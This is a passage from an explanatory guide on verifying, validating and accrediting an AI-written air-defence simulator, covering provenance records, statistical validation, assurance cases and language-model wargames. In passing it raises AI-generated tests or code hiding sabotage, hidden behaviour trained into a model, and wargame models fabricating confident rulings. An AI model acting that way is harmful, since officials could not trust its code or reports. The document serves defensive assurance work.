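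Pinning stops a library from changing unnoticed, but it gives no protection if the pinned version is already bad. A ministry that had pinned the altered version of XZ Utils would have kept the backdoor until somebody told it to switch versions.

A reproducible build protects the step between the source code and the finished program. Two teams build the program separately, on different computers, from the same source and the same pinned libraries. If the process is reproducible, the two results are identical bit for bit. A difference means that something has altered one of them, or that the build has included an irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, which the teams then have to remove. For a Python simulator, the comparison should cover the compiled libraries and the complete package that the analysts install, because the build hardly changes the Python files themselves.

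This catches an attacker who has taken over one build computer, but not a fault in the source code, because both teams would compile the same misplaced draw and get identical programs.

### Component lists and provenance records

The component list that American rules require gives the name and version of every library in the program, including libraries that other libraries need. It is mainly useful when someone announces a backdoor in a library, because the ministry can then search its lists and find out within minutes which simulators contain that library.

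The Department of War also requires a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. The DoW guide describes a similar record that also covers agents' behaviour files. It treats any AI-generated material, including tests, settings and documents, as a supply-chain event when it enters a controlled code repository. This is sensible for the air base, because an altered test that expects 12.0 leakers could protect the faulty code as effectively as a change to the simulator.

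A provenance record goes further and links each piece of code to its origin. An entry for the function that decides shots might look like this.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Shot-decision function, version 14, with its hash |
| Written by | Model name and exact version, session 118, 4 March |
| Instructions | Saved prompt and agent behaviour file, specification version 7 |
| Surroundings | Pinned library list 12, sandbox image 5 |
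| Checks | Tests run, their results, and the model that wrote them |
| Approval | Named reviewer, 6 March |

The software has to make this entry when the AI writes the code because, as Sandelin points out, nobody can tell from a finished function whether a person or an AI wrote it. The record should also be stored where neither the agent nor the developers can edit old entries, because a saboteur would want to change them.

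When a tester finds the misplaced draw, the ministry can use the record to trace it to session 118, then list everything else that session produced, perhaps 40 functions, and check those first. If the specification for that session left out the rule about independent draws, other functions may have the same fault, with no ill intent involved. If the record shows that a person moved the line after the AI had written it correctly, the ministry has to consider sabotage. Sandelin concedes that such records will be imperfect, but argues that narrowing the search is much better than auditing everything.

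### When the supplier itself is in dispute

Officials may object to the company behind a model even if they have found nothing wrong with its code. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic, which develops Claude, a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

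The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

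The government's concern could apply to any company that can change a model while a customer is using it. Running a fixed copy on the ministry's own network would remove much of that influence, but not any behaviour already trained into the model. The case also raises a practical problem for anyone who has used a model that officials later reject. The ministry would have to treat all 60,000 lines as suspect unless it had provenance records identifying the functions that the model wrote, which it could then have rechecked or replaced.

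## From checked code to an approved result

Suppose the ministry has moved the random draw to the right place and every check now passes. The simulator reports 6.96 leakers with four batteries and 2.59 with six, as the specification requires. A real attack could still go very differently, because interceptors might hit less often than the specification assumes, or tend to miss together. To find out, the ministry has to validate the simulator with evidence from outside the computer.

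### Comparing a simulation with the real world

The most detailed official procedure is in DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.102. It covers simulations that replace live data in operational and live-fire tests of weapons, so it would not bind a ministry planning a purchase. Its main steps still suit the air base:

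1. At the start, decide how much uncertainty in the results is acceptable. The ministry needs to know whether two more batteries would stop at least two more missiles per attack, and anything more precise is a bonus.
2. Choose which outputs to compare with live data, such as hits and misses, and which conditions to vary, such as the height and speed of the target.
3. Calculate how many trials it would take to detect an error that matters. Statisticians call this a power analysis.
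4. Run the live trials and the simulation under the same conditions, and compare the results statistically.
5. Report the remaining uncertainty, and any conditions for which there are no live data.

DoD also forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build or tune it. If the ministry got its hit probability of 0.7 from a set of test firings, the simulator will reproduce the hit rate in those firings, so the match is no evidence that the simulator is right.

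*M&S for Test and Evaluation*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), calls for formal statistical tests comparing a simulation with live data wherever such data exist, and warns against averaging the comparison across conditions. A simulator that overstates hits against low-flying missiles and understates them against high-flying ones could match the live trials on average while being wrong about both.

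Comparing only the final result can also mislead. Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, compare a simulated missile flight with a real test flight. Both missiles steered toward the target and missed, but the simulated one took a very different path and missed by half as much, and the final result didn't explain why.

The analysts therefore compared separate parts of the simulation with the test data. The real missile's instruments had recorded improbable accelerations early in the flight, perhaps because of vibration, so the simulation was more believable than the data for that period. Next they fed the real missile's steering commands into the simulation. The simulated missile still flew too low, which pointed to an error in its thrust or drag. Whether that error matters depends on the intended use. A training simulator may only need to show whether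 a target is in range and roughly how long the missile takes to reach it.

When there are few test data, analysts can compare the simulation with one that people already trust, or ask experts. Hall and Turner recommend giving the experts any available data and runs that show how the results change with the inputs, then having them judge the simulation against the agreed criteria. Otherwise the experts tend to discuss how they would have built it.

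Hall and Turner think almost every validation should end with such a review. They are probably right, because someone has to decide whether a mismatch matters. But expert opinion alone is weak evidence. An air-defence specialist with no trial data might find 6.96 leakers and 12.0 leakers equally believable.

### Sixteen historical battles

Past battles are another source of data. Stochastic Warfare, a wargame simulator that is free for noncommercial use, covers periods from ancient Greece to the present. Its developer's *Block 5 Brainstorm* compares the simulator's results with history and concludes that 10 of 16 historical scenarios came out materially wrong. Six had the wrong winner, and four ended in a draw instead of a clear result. The table shows four of the ten.

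| Battle | History | Simulation | Main cause, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafalgar, 1805 | British victory with no British ship sunk | All 23 British ships destroyed | No allowance for better British gunnery and tactics |
| Austerlitz, 1805 | Decisive French victory | Draw with three casualties | The armies started 8 km apart and barely met |
| The Somme, first day, 1916 | About seven British casualties for each German one | Both sides wiped out | Trenches gave the defenders no advantage |
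| Midway, 1942 | Four Japanese carriers sunk | All three American carriers sunk | No allowance for surprise or codebreaking |

The developer blames simplifications in the design, not bugs, for most of these results. The program had about 7,833 automated tests at the time. The developer's summary gives no pass rate, but passing every test would not have prevented these errors, because a test can confirm that the code follows its design without showing that the design leaves out trenches. Stochastic Warfare's home page doesn't indicate whether AI wrote any of the code, so the project is evidence about combat simulators in general, not about AI-written ones.

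The comparison also exposed an ordinary coding error. In the simulation of the 1991 tank battle of 73 Easting, the American force destroyed all 50 Iraqi units without a loss, but the program reported a draw. The variable that marked a tie started as true, and in some cases the code never set it to false.

Whether a simulation matches history can depend on what analysts measure. In a simulation of one 1973 battle on the Golan Heights, the Israelis knocked out about six Syrian tanks for each one they lost, close to the historical ratio. But the simulated Israelis started with 40 tanks against 250 and lost them all, whereas the real defenders lost about 15 and held their ground. An analyst who needed only the ratio might accept this result, but one who wanted to know whether the defence would hold should not.

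A real battle also happens only once. If Midway could easily have gone the other way, a good simulator should sometimes produce a Japanese win, so analysts should simulate each battle many times and see how unusual the historical result is. Luck is a much less convincing explanation for the mismatch at Trafalgar, where the simulation completely reversed the result.

The home page now describes Stochastic Warfare as validated against history and lists the Golan Heights as an example. Later development may well have fixed the problem. But if the developer adjusted the program until it reproduced that battle correctly, the battle is no longer independent evidence. A battle not used for the adjustments would be a better test.

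### How wrong the inputs can be

The ministry has no record of forty missiles attacking this base, so it can't compare the whole simulation with reality. But it can find out which inputs affect the result most and focus its trials on those. A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and records how the result changes. The table shows this for the interceptors' hit probability, along with the decision under the ministry's rule, which is to buy the batteries if they stop at least two more missiles.

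| Hit probability | Leakers, 4 batteries | Leakers, 6 batteries | Missiles saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Buy |
| 0.7 | 6.96 | 2.59 | 4.37 | Buy |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 1.58 | Do not buy |

Better interceptors make the extra batteries less useful, because the first four already stop nearly everything. If *q* is the probability that an interceptor misses, the number of missiles saved is

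(24*q*² + 16*q*) − (16*q*³ + 24*q*²) = 16*q* − 16*q*³.

This falls to two when *q* is about 0.13, so the ministry should buy unless the hit probability is above about 0.87. (It also falls to two if interceptors hit only 7 per cent of the time, but then the ministry has bigger problems.)

The ministry therefore doesn't need to know the hit probability exactly. But 14 hits in 20 test firings would not be enough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit probability would run from about 0.46 to 0.88. With 70 hits in 100 firings, the interval narrows to between 0.60 and 0.79, and buying is the right decision at every value in that range.

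Running more simulated attacks would barely reduce the overall uncertainty. A thousand runs already give the simulator's average for four batteries to within about 0.15 leakers, but uncertainty about the hit probability can move the true average by several leakers. DoD requires estimates of both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, and systematic uncertainty, which does not. Reporting only the statistical uncertainty would make the ministry's figures look far more certain than they are.

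### When the faulty code is closer to reality

The specification also assumes that nothing makes several interceptors miss together. But the interceptors fired at a missile may all rely on the same radar track, which is the radar's running estimate of where that missile is. If the track is bad, they all miss. The faulty program's 12.0 leakers would be the right answer, by the formula for simplified cases, if 30 per cent of tracks were bad and every interceptor with a good track hit.

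The truth could also lie somewhere between independent shots and this extreme. In every row of the table below, a single interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time. Only the reason for the misses changes. (The last three columns are rounded separately.)

| Good tracks | Chance of a hit with a good track | Leakers, 4 batteries | Leakers, 6 batteries | Missiles saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 6.96 | 2.59 | 4.37 |
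| 90% | 78% | 8.27 | 5.22 | 3.04 |
| 75% | 93% | 10.88 | 10.08 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

If a quarter of the tracks are bad, the faulty program gives results closer to the truth than the corrected one does for both numbers of batteries, and also leads to the right decision. The extra batteries stop fewer than two missiles per attack when more than about 17 per cent of tracks are bad.

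Verification can't settle this, because the tests, the proof of fresh draws and the second simulator all take independence from the specification. They would all reject the code that happens to be more realistic. The first pitfall that DOT&E lists for simulations is assuming that events are independent when they are related. Test firings of single interceptors would not reveal the mistake either, because a single interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time in every row.

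To test whether shots are independent, the ministry would have to fire two interceptors at the same target in each trial. If shots are independent, both miss 9 per cent of the time. If a quarter of tracks are bad, both miss about 25 per cent of the time. A power analysis shows how many trials are needed to tell these cases apart. Suppose the ministry runs 30 trials and concludes that shots are related if both interceptors miss in six or more. If shots are in fact independent, it would wrongly conclude that they are related less than 5 per cent of the time. If a quarter of tracks are bad, it would detect the relationship about 80 per cent of the time. But 30 trials use 60 interceptors, nearly as many as four batteries hold.

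Testing the radar alone would be much cheaper. DoD allows analysts to validate a model in parts, along with the connections between them, when full trials are impractical. The ministry could fly target aircraft past the radar without firing anything. If 20 of 200 passes gave bad tracks, the true share would probably lie between 6 and 15 per cent, below the 17 per cent that would change the decision.

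Even if the shared draw turned out to be fairly realistic, the ministry should still correct the code. The faulty program has no setting for the quality of the radar tracks. The ministry should instead change the specification so that each missile has one draw for its track and each shot has its own draw for the hit:

```
for missile in attack:
    good_track = random() < 0.90
    for shot in shots_at(missile):
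        if good_track and random() < 0.778:
            missile.destroyed = True
```

With these values, the simulator reports 8.27 and 5.22 leakers. The ministry would still buy the batteries, but it would expect them to stop about three more missiles per attack instead of more than four.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

The official who decides whether to approve the simulator has test results, proofs, review notes and trial data from several teams. An assurance case arranges them into an argument that the simulator is fit for its intended use. The best-known kind is the safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

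An assurance case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Engineers often draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, arguments and evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

Feakins and colleagues criticise cases that attach evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. In the air base example, agreement between the two simulators is good evidence about the code only if the second AI wrote its simulator without seeing the first program. The case should state that reason so that a reader can challenge it.

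A one-page version for the air base might begin with this claim: "Simulator version 22 is fit for deciding whether to add two batteries at this base to defend against an attack by forty missiles of the current type." The rest of the page would support it. All the results in the table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The specification fits the decision | The air-defence specialist and the accrediting official approved version 8, which includes bad radar tracks | It has no rule for enemy missiles that would miss the base anyway |
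| The adjudication code follows the specification | Two interceptors let a missile through in 139 of 1,000 tests, against 144 expected. A proof covers the random draws. Two people read all 150 functions | The readers found only 7 of 10 planted faults |
| The rest of the program does not distort the count | A simulator by a different AI gave the same result for every shot in all 2,000 study runs | Both simulators follow the same specification |
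| The ministry used the code it checked | File hashes match, and the study ran on an isolated computer | Nobody can inspect the AI model itself for hidden behaviour |
| The inputs are realistic | 70 hits in 100 firings, and 20 bad tracks in 200 radar passes | No trial has included decoys or forty missiles at once |
| The decision survives reasonable errors | The batteries save about three missiles, and at least two if single interceptors hit no more than 77 per cent of the time | The firings do not rule out a figure as high as 79 per cent |

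The gaps belong on the same page because someone has to accept them. In Hall and Turner's procedure, the checkers recommend full accreditation if the remaining risk is low. If it is higher, they can recommend accreditation with limits, accreditation after changes, or no accreditation. The accrediting official then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work.

For the air base, the accrediting official could approve the simulator for this one decision and exclude attacks with decoys from the approval. The official who buys the batteries should also sign, because the last row describes that official's risk. If interceptors are better than the trials suggest, the ministry will pay for two batteries that stop fewer than two missiles per attack. The buyer might gladly accept this, since the opposite mistake would leave the base exposed.

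### Wargames run by a language model

Unlike the finished air-base simulator, some wargames use a language model while they run, to play commanders, decide the outcome of their actions, or both. Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position* that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning one that outsiders can check.

The main reason is that the text a language model writes determines both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened. For example, a model playing the attacker might announce that it has jammed the base's radar, and another acting as umpire might rule that the jamming worked. There may be no equation or table behind that ruling for anyone to check.

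The paper names five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and a failure of strategic imagination. Decision laundering would occur at the air base if officials had already decided against the batteries and then cited a game as their reason. Matlin and Riedl also argue that ordinary benchmarks can't show that such games are safe to rely on. They would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI systems that influence decisions. These wargames can expose failures, but completing one in which nothing went wrong doesn't amount to a safety case.

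Other critics object to the method itself. An article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks (2026) calls it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming, because wargames exist to study how people think. On this view, even a well-documented game of this kind would reveal little about a conflict that people control. A second, more optimistic article in War on the Rocks predicts that AI will transform wargaming and calls for shared methods and best practices, but warns that models fabricate information and give their answers with high confidence.

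One objection to requiring safety cases is that they can become paperwork. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases written only to justify what an organisation has already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that developers of advanced AI should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that the problem comes from writing the case at the end. The air-base example supports them. If the ministry had listed its assumptions at the start, someone could have asked for the radar trial before anyone wrote the code.

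The ministry could ask someone from outside the project to try to refute the case, and give them time to run new tests. If that person can't change the outcome, the review is a formality, even if the document looks good.

Another objection is that waiting for a full case can delay useful analysis. If the trials take a year, the base spends that year with four batteries. Planners also use quick games to find ideas, and a game that helps them spot an overlooked line of attack is useful even if its casualty figures are worthless.

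The objection is strong against a rule that treats every use alike, and Matlin and Riedl's wording is broad enough to cover a game that only gives a planner an idea. It would be more sensible to require a more detailed case when the decision relies more heavily on the result, just as Hall and Turner limit checking to what the intended use requires. Half a page on what the model did and which figures to ignore may be enough for an afternoon's discussion, but officials need the full case if they want to cite the game's results as a reason to buy or not to buy. A ministry that can't wait can also decide on other grounds and record that the simulation was not ready.

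### What to redo after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of the code and one question. When the ministry added bad radar tracks to the specification, some of its evidence went out of date. With two interceptors, a missile should now get through about 144 times in 1,000 instead of 90. The old test accepted anything from 60 to 120, so it would reject the correct new code. The proof also covers the old rule, and the second AI must write its simulator again from the new specification. The test with one interceptor still applies because single shots still hit 70 per cent of the time.

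The table suggests what to redo after other changes.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| AI rewrites code outside the adjudication functions | All automated tests, the search for code that can affect the number of leakers, and the comparison with the second simulator |
| AI rewrites an adjudication function | All of the above, plus the proofs and the human reading and approval of that function |
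| Someone changes the specification | Its approval, the expected test results, the proofs, the second simulator and the sensitivity analysis, plus validation of whatever changed |
| New intelligence changes an input, such as missile speed | Approval of the input, the study runs and the sensitivity analysis, plus validation if the new value lies outside the range of the trials |
| The ministry asks a new question | The intended use, the acceptance criteria and the accreditation, plus any check that does not cover the new conditions |

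After any change to the code, the ministry should repeat the 2,000 study runs with the same random numbers. If every shot has the same result as before, the validation evidence still applies. If any result differs, someone has to explain why before the ministry uses the new figures. Saying that the AI only tidied the code is not an explanation, because moving the random draw up one line would also look like tidying.

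The ministry should also limit how often an AI rewrites the simulator. An AI can produce a new version in minutes, but people need about ten hours to reread the adjudication code. The ministry could reasonably freeze the code before the study and save all but urgent changes for the next version.

A new question needs a new accreditation, but according to DOT&E the work can usually focus on what has changed. Suppose the ministry next wants to study an eighty-missile attack. The program stops with an error above forty missiles, and an AI could remove that limit in seconds. The tests of single shots would still apply. But the radar passes involved one aircraft at a time, and a radar that tracks one target well may lose track of many when there are eighty. DoD accepts that missing live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions, and the ministry would have to find new evidence about the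 radar or do without simulation results for eighty missiles.
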